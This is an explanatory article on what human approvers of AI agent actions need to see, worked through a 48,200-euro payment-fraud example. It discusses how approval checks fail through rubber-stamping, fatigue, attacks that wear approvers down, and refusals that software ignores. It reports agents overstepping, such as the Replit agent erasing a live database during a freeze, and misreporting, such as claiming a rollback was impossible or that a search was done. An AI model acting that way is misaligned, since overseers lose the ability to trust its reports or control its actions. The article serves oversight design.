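# Evidence packets for human approvers of AI actions: what an approver must see to make a real decision

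## What an approval is, and when it is a decision

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email, running a command on a computer, changing a customer record or paying a bill. Many agents stop before the more consequential steps and ask a person, the approver, for permission. Cloudflare's guide for developers, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, gives payments, deletions and external communications as typical cases. Engineers call this arrangement a "human in the loop". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the simplest and most common safeguard on agents.

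Approval is a safeguard only if the approver's answer depends on whether the action is right. This is hard for others to check, because the log records the same "yes" whether the approver considered the request or approved it without thinking.

### How the step works

The language model inside an agent produces text, which changes nothing on its own. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a function and supplies its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. Other software reads the call and carries it out. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the model as proposing, the surrounding software as mediating, and the environment as changing. The approval step is part of the surrounding software, so it can hold an action back however confident the model's text sounds.

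LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a manual for developers who build agents, describes the approval process. The software compares each tool call with a policy the developer has written, which might require permission to write a file but not to read data. If the call needs permission, the software halts the run and saves its state so the approver can answer later. The approver can accept the call as it stands, edit its arguments, or reject it with a comment that goes back to the model. In LangChain's example of an edit, the approver changes an email's recipient before it is sent. The run then resumes from the saved state. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the same pause and resumption in that company's toolkit.

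A programmer asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder. The command appears on her screen and does not run unless she approves it. If she refuses, the model receives her refusal and can propose something else. *Trustworthy agents*, from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives an office example. An employee gives an agent the receipts from a business trip, and the agent reads the amounts, sorts them and prepares the claim. Its instructions may forbid it to submit anything until the employee confirms.

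The evidence packet is everything the approver can see, or open from the same screen, when deciding. It often contains little. *Tool Approval*, the manual for a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a default display that shows only the function and its arguments. Some products show less, prompting the approver with only a short description of the next action.

### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

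An action that needs approval does not run until the approver agrees to it. When someone monitors a running system instead, the action goes ahead unless they stop it in time. Other people review only finished work, to correct it or learn from it. A hospital may use all three kinds of oversight at once. A radiologist may have to approve an AI-drafted report by signing it before it enters the patient's file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes further roles around such a tool: a senior radiologist who audits diagnostic decisions, and safety officers who monitor whether the tool's performance drifts.

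People shift between these arrangements as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these changes as a move from approving each step to active monitoring. That may be so, but users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that runs without stopping.

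Checking afterwards suits actions that someone can undo, but it is too late for irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public API looked irreversible.

### The test for rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving an action regardless of whether it is right. The test is whether the approver would still have approved the action if it had been wrong.

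An accounts-payable agent, which handles a company's bills, asks a clerk to approve a 48,200-euro payment to a supplier. The supplier's bank details in the company's records changed six days ago. The change may have come from the supplier or from a fraudster posing as the supplier.

Suppose the clerk says yes, and the supplier really had moved to a new bank. The payment was correct, but her approval was still a rubber stamp if she would also have approved the fraudster's account number. Effort is not enough either, because she might spend ten minutes on the invoice, find every line in order, and learn nothing about who changed the bank details. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who worked on programming tasks with an agent, distinguishes perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were, and behavioural oversight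 is what they did to look for evidence. Oversight counts as effective only if the person found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had planted.

Planting defects is the practical way to run the test, since nobody can repeat a real decision with different facts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organisations insert known errors into an agent's output and record whether the overseer catches them. It also warns that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

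A high approval rate does not show whether approvers are evaluating the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also says that most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3 requests in 100 are wrong, a flawless approver would approve 97%, but so, on average, would someone who paid no attention and rejected 3% at random. A high rate does not show that people trust the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

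### Two error rates

What separates the flawless approver from the inattentive one is which requests they refuse, and that takes two numbers. The unsafe approval rate is the share of wrong or forbidden actions that approvers let through. The legitimate approval rate is the share of proper actions that they let through. Here are invented figures for a clerk who has handled 200 requests:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
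|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or forbidden action | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Proper action | 171 | 9 | 180 |

Her unsafe approval rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and her legitimate approval rate is 171 out of 180, or 95%. An approver who refused everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero, but their legitimate approval rate would also be zero, and the company would pay none of its suppliers. Hossain and colleagues report the two rates together because a new screen can reduce unsafe approvals just by making people reject everything.

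The two rates also measure rubber-stamping. Someone who approves everything scores 100% on both, and someone who approves nine requests in ten at random scores about 90% on both. The rates are equal, apart from chance, whenever the answer does not depend on whether the action is right, so the gap between them (55 points for the clerk) measures how much her judgment adds. Overall accuracy hides this when wrong requests are rare. The clerk answers 183 of the 200 correctly, or 91.5%, while someone who approves all of them gets 90%.

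Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study such yes-or-no judgments, takes the analysis one step further. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies it to AI systems that review recommendations, distinguishes sensitivity, or how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, from the criterion, which is where the reviewer draws the line between them. In the standard formula, sensitivity is

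$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer refuses, *F* is the share of proper actions that the reviewer refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the clerk, *H* is 0.60 and *F* is 0.05, which gives a *d′* of about 1.9. A rubber stamp has a *d′* of zero.

Suppose a fraud warning makes the clerk more suspicious but no better informed. Her *d′* stays at 1.9 while her line moves. If she now refuses 80% of the wrong requests, the formula implies that she also refuses about 15% of the proper ones. Her unsafe approval rate has halved, from 40% to 20%. Anyone who saw only that rate would think the warning had improved her judgment, but she is no better at telling good payments from bad ones.

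### Automation bias and habituation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. The idea comes from research on cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Kathleen Mosier and colleagues' description of people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Mosier, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and they missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. It also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and they followed an average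 of 3.92. Across all 100 events, the students with the aid still did somewhat better. In separate written scenarios, Skitka gave the computer's advice and the gauge readings equal prominence, and the preference for the computer disappeared. She concluded that people fail to look for the other evidence, rather than seeing it and dismissing it. Prominence was not the only difference, since the scenarios involved no aircraft to steer, but the result is a reason to put contrary evidence on the approval screen itself.

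Habituation is the fading of attention to a request that a person sees repeatedly. It needs separate treatment from automation bias because an approver can grow used to prompts from an agent she does not trust at all. Human-factors researchers know the problem from alarms and warnings. For computer dialogs, Hossain and colleagues trace it to work on consent boxes and security warnings by Böhme and Köpsell in 2010 and Akhawe and Felt in 2013. Anthropic has measured something similar in people approving an agent's commands. Paid testers, who did not know what the company was measuring, saw one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness would produce the same decline, and the industry's usual term, "approval fatigue", covers both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI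 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear approvers down.

### What an approver needs besides information

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer meets four conditions. She must know enough about the situation, have the power to change the outcome, control her own attention and actions, and want to do the job properly. Only the first condition directly concerns information. In an office, the other three mean having time, competence, authority to refuse, and freedom from any penalty for refusing.

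Time is the easiest thing to take away from an approver. If confirming a change of bank details takes a ten-minute phone call, and the clerk has forty payments to clear in an hour, the clerk will not make the call.

Experience and training in AI do not fully protect people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult flawed ChatGPT advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic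 reasoning than those whose advice was free of errors.

Authority to refuse means that a refusal stops the action. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. Software can produce them by accident. LangChain, for example, lets developers set a condition that decides which calls need approval, and the software evaluates that condition again when the run resumes. If the second check finds that no approval was necessary, the tool runs even if the person refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the worry that an agent may also reach the forbidden result by another route. Lack of authority also seems to affect how people see their own position. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less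 causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one.

Refusing can also be hard for an approver who has every right to refuse. If she must file a report each time she overrides the system, and doubts that she could justify herself, she may let a suspect action pass. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of agents have conflicting roles from the start, because the person who wants the task finished must also guard against mistakes in it. They recommend assigning the approval to someone who does not benefit from the output, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A clerk whose manager counts the invoices she settles each day has a reason to approve a payment whether or not the supplier's bank account is correct.

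## The theoretical argument: why an approver without evidence adds little

A clerk with plenty of time, good training and full authority to refuse still cannot pick out a fraudulent payment that looks exactly like a sound one. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, makes this precise and provides a way to calculate what one extra fact on the approval screen would be worth.

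### When right and wrong look the same

Suppose the agent's request reads "Pay supplier invoice, 48,200 euros" and nothing more. The clerk sees those words if the new bank account belongs to the supplier, and she sees the same words if it belongs to a fraudster. Write *v* for what is on the screen. If she goes by the screen alone, she follows some rule, perhaps a partly random one, that approves a request showing *v* with probability *q(v)*. Her unsafe and legitimate approval rates are then

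$$P(\text{approve}\mid\text{wrong})=\sum_v q(v)\,P(v\mid\text{wrong})$$

$$P(\text{approve}\mid\text{right})=\sum_v q(v)\,P(v\mid\text{right})$$

If each screen is equally likely to appear whether the action is right or wrong, an approver will approve right and wrong actions at the same rate, whatever rule she uses. She can reduce the harm from wrong actions only by blocking an equal share of right ones.

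If the screens differ a little, the same algebra limits how well she can do. When a screen adds a single yes-or-no fact to the request, the gap between her approval rates for right and wrong actions cannot exceed the difference between how often that fact appears with wrong actions and how often it appears with right ones.

Such look-alikes come up easily in agent work. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. Hossain and colleagues observe that what the approver needs to know may lie outside the action. An email with a spreadsheet attached looks the same whether the agent built the spreadsheet from public figures or from the payroll. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) includes unfair outputs among the things an overseer has to detect. These are even harder to detect,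 because one rejected job application may look reasonable even if the system accepts equally weak ones from another group.

The argument covers only what the clerk learns from the screen, and she may know other things, perhaps because she spoke to the supplier yesterday. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a test for such outside knowledge in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Researchers collect people's unaided decisions and calculate whether an ideal statistical decision-maker would do better with those decisions and the system's data than with the data alone. If it would, the people know something that isn't in the data.

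An approval step can be useful even when the approver has no extra information. A dishonest employee may not attempt a payment that a colleague has to approve. While a request waits, the supplier may ring to complain, or the person who asked for the payment may notice a mistake. After a loss, the company has someone to question. The step also has a political use, since the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, as Bainbridge (1983) remarked in *Ironies of Automation*. But none of these benefits depends on the approver judging the payment correctly, and a timer would provide the delay with less work.

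### One payment, with and without a fact

The figures in this example are invented. Two per cent of payment requests are fraudulent, every request is for 48,200 euros, and the company loses the whole sum if the clerk approves a fraud. Holding a genuine payment costs 1,500 euros in late fees, staff time and damage to the relationship with the supplier, while holding a fraudulent one costs nothing.

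If *p* is the chance that a request is fraudulent, approving it has an expected cost of 48,200*p* and holding it has an expected cost of 1,500(1 − *p*). Holding is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{1{,}500}{48{,}200+1{,}500}\approx 3.0\%$$

With a bare prompt, the clerk can only assign every request the same 2% chance of fraud. The cheapest policy is then to approve them all, so rubber-stamping is rational. If 4% of requests were fraudulent, the cheapest policy would be to hold them all, which takes no more judgment.

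Now the company adds one line to the screen when it applies, "no call-back to the supplier on record". A call-back is a phone call to a number the company already had, to confirm that the supplier changed its bank details. Suppose the line appears on 90% of fraudulent requests and 5% of genuine ones. Out of 1,000 requests, 20 are fraudulent and 980 are genuine, so the line appears on 18 fraudulent requests and 49 genuine ones. The chance of fraud is 18 in 67, or 27%, when the line appears, and 2 in 933, or 0.2%, when it does not. The clerk should hold the 67 and approve the rest.

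| Policy, per 1,000 requests | Frauds paid | Genuine payments held | Loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20 | 0 | 964,000 |
| Hold everything | 0 | 980 | 1,470,000 |
| Hold half at random | 10 | 490 | 1,217,000 |
| Hold if there is no call-back on record | 2 | 49 | 169,900 |

The extra line saves about 794 euros per request. Decision theorists call this saving the value of information. Guo and colleagues define it by comparing the best expected result with the information to the best expected result without it:

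$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,w)\mid v\right]\right]-\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,w)\right]$$

Here *w* is the true state (fraudulent or genuine), *a* is the choice (approve or hold), and *u* is the payoff, which in this example is the negative of the loss. In the first term, the decision-maker can choose separately for each screen *v*. In the second, she must make one choice for all requests because she has nothing to tell them apart.

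By this definition, a fact can be true and relevant but have no value. If a detail appears on half of the fraudulent payments and 40% of the genuine ones, seeing it raises the chance of fraud from 2% to about 2.5%. That is still below 3.0%, so the clerk approves the payment anyway. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) states that information is valuable to the extent that it could, in theory, improve a decision. The detail might be worth showing beside other facts that together raise the chance above 3.0%, but by itself it takes up room on the screen without changing the decision.

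### Where the approver should draw the line

Signal detection theory arrives at the same answer by another route, which is handy for comparing one piece of evidence with another. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how often a piece of evidence appears with wrong actions divided by how often it appears with right ones. The clerk should hold a payment when

$$\frac{P(v\mid\text{wrong})}{P(v\mid\text{right})}>\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\text{cost of holding a genuine payment}}{\text{cost of approving a fraud}}$$

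The right-hand side is 49 × 1,500 / 48,200, or about 1.5. A missing call-back has a likelihood ratio of 18, far above this threshold, but a bare prompt has a ratio of exactly 1, which is below it.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain why the best threshold for acting depends on how common the problem is and on what each kind of error costs. In their illustration, a radiologist who acts on a 5% chance of breast cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting on a 2% chance raises those figures to 95 and 50. She has a real choice between the two thresholds because the images help her judge which women are more likely to have cancer, while a clerk who sees only a bare prompt has no such evidence.

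This affects who is to blame when a fraud goes through. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as using one that is too strict. By that standard, the clerk who approves every bare prompt is not over-relying on the agent. A manager who urged her to be more vigilant would make things worse, because she could only refuse payments at random. For every fraud she stopped that way, she would hold 49 genuine payments on average, and the company would spend 73,500 euros to save 48,200.

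### What a rationale adds

An agent's stated reasons don't help the approver detect fraud if they are the same for every request. Suppose the agent writes under each one, "The invoice matches the purchase order, and the account number matches the supplier's record." Once a fraudster has changed the record, both claims are true of the fraudulent payment too. Because the approver sees the same sentence whether or not the payment is fraudulent, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of fraud stays at 2%, however well the sentence is written.

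A rationale carries information if the agent would write something different when the action is wrong. An agent that reliably writes "I found no confirmation of the new account" whenever there is none gives the clerk the same fact as the extra line on her screen. A rationale also helps if it makes a claim that would fail a check if it were false. If the agent writes "The supplier confirmed the account by phone on 3 March", the clerk can check the call log, which will have no entry if nobody made the call. The evidence then comes from the log, and the rationale tells her where to look.

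Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's input data and its prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. The proof rests on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot make it more useful for any decision. An agent's rationale may draw on records that the approver has not seen, so she can learn something new from it, but no more about the payment than those records contain.

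The same paper describes how a redundant explanation can still help people, who are not ideal decision-makers. Someone who takes in the data imperfectly may find the explanation easier to use than the data. A rationale that points to the one altered line in a forty-page supplier file would help in this way.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, because a general statement about a model's reliability can help people make better use of their own knowledge. The disagreement matters less for approvals than it seems, because approvers need evidence either way. A note that the agent has missed altered bank details before gives a clerk a reason to open the call log, but she cannot verify the payment unless the log contains relevant evidence.

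Several pieces of evidence may also amount to only one. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its weight. Suppose the clerk finds the same account number in the invoice, the supplier record and the agent's summary. If the number in all three came from one letter that the fraudster sent, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the letter alone.

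### The price of checking

So far the clerk has had the fact on her screen without having to look for it. Suppose instead that she has to look for the call-back in another system, which takes five minutes per request, and that she has 40 requests to clear in an hour. She can look up at most 12, even if she does nothing else. If she picks the 12 at random and approves the other 28 unchecked, the expected loss is about 726,000 euros per 1,000 requests, compared with 170,000 when the fact was on the screen, even though the company held the same record in both cases.

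Verification cost is the time and effort that a check takes, and a person will make the check only if it seems worth that time and effort to her. The company should want every look-up, since five minutes of a clerk's time costs far less than 794 euros. But the company would lose the 48,200 euros, while the clerk bears the five minutes, the growing queue and perhaps a complaint from the supplier. A link to the evidence may therefore satisfy an auditor without changing what the clerk does.

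Approval requests also compete for a reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. Under the second, which looks safer, the reviewer is tired by the three-hundredth routine request and clicks through the dangerous one. On this view, each harmless action sent for approval takes attention away from the harmful ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that good oversight need not put every action before a person. Limits on what a system may do without further permission can reduce the reviewer's load and leave people free for the most important decisions.

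Bainbridge reported a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when a computer helped the operator, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

### Coming to a situation late

In the payment example, the decision depends on one fact whose meaning is known. Many approvals are harder because the approver has to work out what is going on before she can tell which facts matter. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the theory of situation awareness for pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators who face this problem. Her *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (1994) divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For the clerk, the first level is seeing that the account number changed six days ago, which a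 bare prompt doesn't show her. The second is realising that nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier. The third is seeing that the money will be hard to recover once it leaves tonight.

Endsley argues that even the best-trained people make the wrong decision if they misunderstand the situation. Her example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down a commercial airliner, killing everyone aboard. The crew had confusing identification signals and lacked correct information about the plane's changes in altitude. They took it for a hostile aircraft and followed their procedure for one that ignored warnings. Endsley attributes the error to their misunderstanding of the situation rather than to the decision they based on it. More training in when to refuse would not help an approver who makes this kind of mistake.

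An approver is badly placed to form such a picture because she arrives after someone or something else has done the work. Bainbridge described the same problem among operators of automated industrial plants. People who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from the automatic controls has had no such preparation, must act on minimal information, and has lost skill from lack of practice. The irony in her title is that the human contribution may become more crucial as the system becomes more advanced, while automation removes the practice and knowledge the person needs.

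Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. They write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The clerk does have one advantage over Bainbridge's operators, who must respond while a reactor is failing. The approval step holds the payment until she decides, so she has time to read what the agent read, if she can access it and her queue allows.

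Bainbridge also raised a more troubling objection. If a company uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a task, it makes little sense to ask a human to judge whether the computer is right. She called this "an impossible task". She added that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that people can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. The objection is strongest when the approver has to repeat the agent's judgment, such as by rereading 300 contracts, and weaker when a separate fact can settle the matter. For example, the clerk can see that nobody telephoned the supplier without being better than the agent at reading invoices.

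### Whether people use what they are given

In theory, extra information can never do harm, because a decision-maker can always ignore it and choose as before. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes this argument but notes that real people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight. For example, Pew, in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who took off without setting the flaps after an interruption to their checklist. They had received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so when the plane failed to climb properly they blamed the wind rather than the missing flap setting.

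Bainbridge doubted that procedures could force people to pay attention. She wrote that plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A rule requiring the clerk to type the new account number before approving it might fail the same way.

Guo and colleagues compared theoretical and actual value by reanalysing two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words that had influenced a model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7, even though random marks contain no information about the review. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations raised or lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The theory fits the second result, since those explanations contained little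 information that people's own judgments had missed. It cannot explain the gain from random highlighting, which must have changed how people read or answered.

The calculations also assume that each action is either right or wrong. That is fair for fraud, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that people who labelled the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When competent reviewers disagree about the right answer, an approver's error rate depends on whose answer the researcher takes as correct. The evidence figures can also change. A fraudster who learns that clerks look for a call-back may find a way to fake one, and the line would then appear on far fewer than 90% of frauds.

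Even if every figure is right, the evidence reduces losses only if the clerk keeps acting on it. Of the 67 payments she would hold because of it, 49 are genuine, so nearly three in four holds would delay a supplier who did nothing wrong. Holding all 67 is still the cheapest policy by a wide margin. If those 49 suppliers complain and she starts approving such payments, the expected loss returns to 964,000 euros, even though she still sees the evidence.

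## The packet field by field, worked out for one payment

The bare prompt "Pay invoice 4471?" omits the amount, the payee, the account and the rule that governs the payment. The table below gives a full evidence packet for that payment, which is 48,200 euros to the supplier whose bank details changed six days ago. The supplier and records are invented, and the example is set on 10 March.

| Field | What the clerk can see for invoice 4471 | Who supplies it |
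|---|---|---|
| Exact action | One transfer of 48,200.00 euros to Halden Pumps, account ending 7702 (full number on screen), reference 4471, in tonight's 18:00 payment run | The payment software, from the call it will carry out |
| Instruction and policy, word for word | Finance manager, 9 March: "Pay the supplier invoices that fall due this week." Payments policy, section 2: "Clerks may approve payments up to 50,000 euros." Section 6: "No payment to changed bank details before a call-back to a number we already held." | The task record and the policy file |
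| Present state and what would change | Invoice open, due 12 March, no earlier payment against it. Supplier's account changed on 4 March (old number ended 3318). After the transfer: invoice paid, company balance down from 312,450 to 264,250 euros | The accounting system, read at 14:10 today |
| Rationale (the agent's claim, unchecked) | "The invoice matches the purchase order, and the account number matches the supplier's record. Paying today avoids a late fee." | The agent |
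| Basis of each claim | Amount: purchase order 2210, 12 February. Account: supplier record, last edited 4 March from a letter emailed that day. Late fee: 2024 contract, clause 9, 1% from 13 March | Software that links each claim to a stored record |
| Consequence | "This would send 48,200 euros to an account we have never paid, with no call-back to the supplier on record." | Software, from recorded events |
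| Missing or contrary evidence, and assumptions | Missing: any call-back in the call log for 4 to 10 March. Contrary: all 11 earlier payments went to the account ending 3318. Assumed: the letter came from the supplier | Software, from the policy's list of required records; the agent adds its assumptions |
| Reach, reversibility and silence | One payment to one supplier. The company can cancel until 18:00, and after that recovery depends on the other bank. If nobody answers by 17:30, the payment stays unsent and the finance manager receives the request | A register of actions that engineers maintain |
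| Options | Approve, edit, ask for a call-back, refuse with a reason, or pass to the finance manager | The approval software |

Some developers already build cards with part of this content. CopilotKit's *Governed Action Approval UI*, a guide for builders of agent interfaces, recommends showing the user the proposed action, the reason, the policy behind the request and what happens next. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, the manual for a tool that presents agents' actions to an operator, adds the likely damage, an undo procedure and a deadline. Neither design has a field for the records behind the agent's reasons or for missing evidence, and those two fields should lead the approver to stop this payment.

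### The action, the rule and the present state

Seeing the exact action lets an approver catch a wrong amount or payee, but often only if they can compare it with the instruction. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on work in simulated banks. In one task, the agent had to pay two suppliers instalments of 6,720 and 4,760 dollars. In five of eight attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 instead paid the full remaining balances of 19,200 and 13,600 dollars. Neither sum looks odd by itself, so an approver would need to see the authorised instalments on the same screen.

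The packet quotes the instruction and the policy word for word because a paraphrase can lose the clause that matters. A summary such as "Complies with supplier policy" would leave out section 6. Hossain and colleagues also want the original wording on the screen so people judge the action against what they asked for rather than what they remember asking for. The agent should not choose which clauses to quote, because it could quote section 2 and omit section 6. A fixed table can attach both sections to every supplier payment.

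The present state shows the approver when an earlier step has already done what the proposed action would do. In 27 of 32 attempts, Rupawalla's models charged a customer twice for processing the same returned payments. All four models sometimes made this error, crediting amounts that already had the fees taken out and then charging the fees separately. It usually left the customer $344.20 short. An approver who saw only the second charge would have seen a legitimate fee for the right amount.

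If the action edits a record, the approver should see the old and new text side by side. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, the agents replaced a review note in 31 of 32 attempts, deleting its statement that the supporting materials were already attached.

### The agent's reasons and the records behind them

The rationale can expose a misunderstanding, such as an agent that thinks it is paying a deposit when the invoice is for the final balance. The rationale needs a label because readers easily mistake it for a finding. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an invented insurance case in which software extracts three separate exceptions to the underwriting rules from a file. The agent condenses them into "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, and a junior underwriter approves based on that summary. They propose storing the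 summary as a claim beside the three exceptions, so that anyone can see the mismatch.

The basis field gives the record that supports each claim, with its source and date. The approver can then see when a claim has no supporting record, or when the record is old or about a different case. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up one charge and then proposes to refund another. Even if both charges are for 49.99 dollars, the look-up does not establish the amount of the second charge. Likewise, a call-back from January that confirmed the account ending 3318 is not evidence for the account ending 7702.

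Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two software set-ups. On tasks that called for a single action, the agents that acted did so before they had all the required evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of attempts, depending on the set-up. The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these tasks. Three set-ups still acted in about half the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the agent had queried the tool that should have held the record. An agent can therefore truthfully write "I checked the call log" when its search found nothing, so the basis field has to show what the search returned.

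Software can verify only part of this. According to Bhadane and colleagues, it can establish that a required record exists, where it came from and whether a claim matches the recorded facts, but not whether the claim is correct. Suppose the log contains a call-back, but the colleague who made it dialled the number in the fraudster's letter. The record is genuine, but it proves nothing about the supplier. The clerk could catch this if the packet showed the number dialled and where it came from.

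### Consequences, gaps and ways out

A consequence statement shows harm that no single step reveals. In the interface that Hossain and colleagues built, and later tried on 80 people, one such statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then identifies who would receive it. It leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action is a violation. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, so each statement links to the events that support it.

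Missing evidence is the hardest field to fill because the records don't show what is absent. Software can report a missing call-back only if someone has already written a rule that changed bank details require one. The field will therefore be blank both when the evidence is complete and when something is missing that nobody thought to require. Contrary evidence is easier to find, since comparing this payment with past ones shows that the account is new.

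Engineers should decide whether an action counts as reversible, because agents can be wrong about that too. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* recount how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025 during a declared freeze on changes. The agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. The opposite error, calling an irreversible action reversible, is more dangerous because the approver may check the action less carefully.

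The screen also has to state what happens if the approver doesn't respond. Under UT Austin's rule, an operator's unavailability never counts as permission. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, likewise advises denying the action if supervisors are unreachable. Delaying the Halden Pumps payment incurs a late fee of 482 euros from 13 March. A clerk who knows that figure can compare it with the 48,200 euros at risk.

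A clerk who can only answer "yes" or "no" has to refuse a payment that may be good if she needs one more fact, so the packet also lets her ask for a call-back. Escalation is for cases outside the approver's authority. In the insurance example, the junior underwriter could press the approval button but lacked the seniority that the rules required for a property worth 8.2 million dollars. If the clerk edits the amount or the account, she creates a new action, and the software has to build a new packet for it.

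### Building the packet from recorded events

Only the rationale and the assumptions come from the agent. Hossain and colleagues use a recorder that captures each of the agent's tool calls, along with its arguments, the resources involved and the observed effects. The recorder never reads the agent's description of its own work.

The recorder holds two runs of events for invoice 4471. On 4 March the agent opened an emailed letter and copied the account number from it into the supplier record. On 10 March it read the invoice and the supplier record, searched the call log, found nothing and wrote the payment file. The agent mentioned neither the letter nor the failed search in its rationale. Software can join the events into the consequence statement with a fixed template, so no language model has to interpret them.

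Long tasks produce far more events than this. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) groups them by fixed rules, joining each user demand to the actions that followed and the responses those actions produced. Every item keeps a link to its place in the original record. When eight language models reviewed software projects and agents' work, they were better at finding the relevant evidence with this arrangement than with the raw material in most settings. Because the reviewers were models, the comparison does not show how much the grouping would help a clerk.

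The program that draws the screen needs the same protection as the recorder. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, requires the interface where a user gives consent to run on deterministic code, with no language model processing. Otherwise an agent could describe one payment on the screen and submit another.

### Lineage: where a file came from

Lineage is the record of which earlier data a file or message was made from. Hossain and colleagues' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, tracks it with a conservative rule. When an agent writes a new file *z′* after reading the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file keeps the ancestry of all of them:

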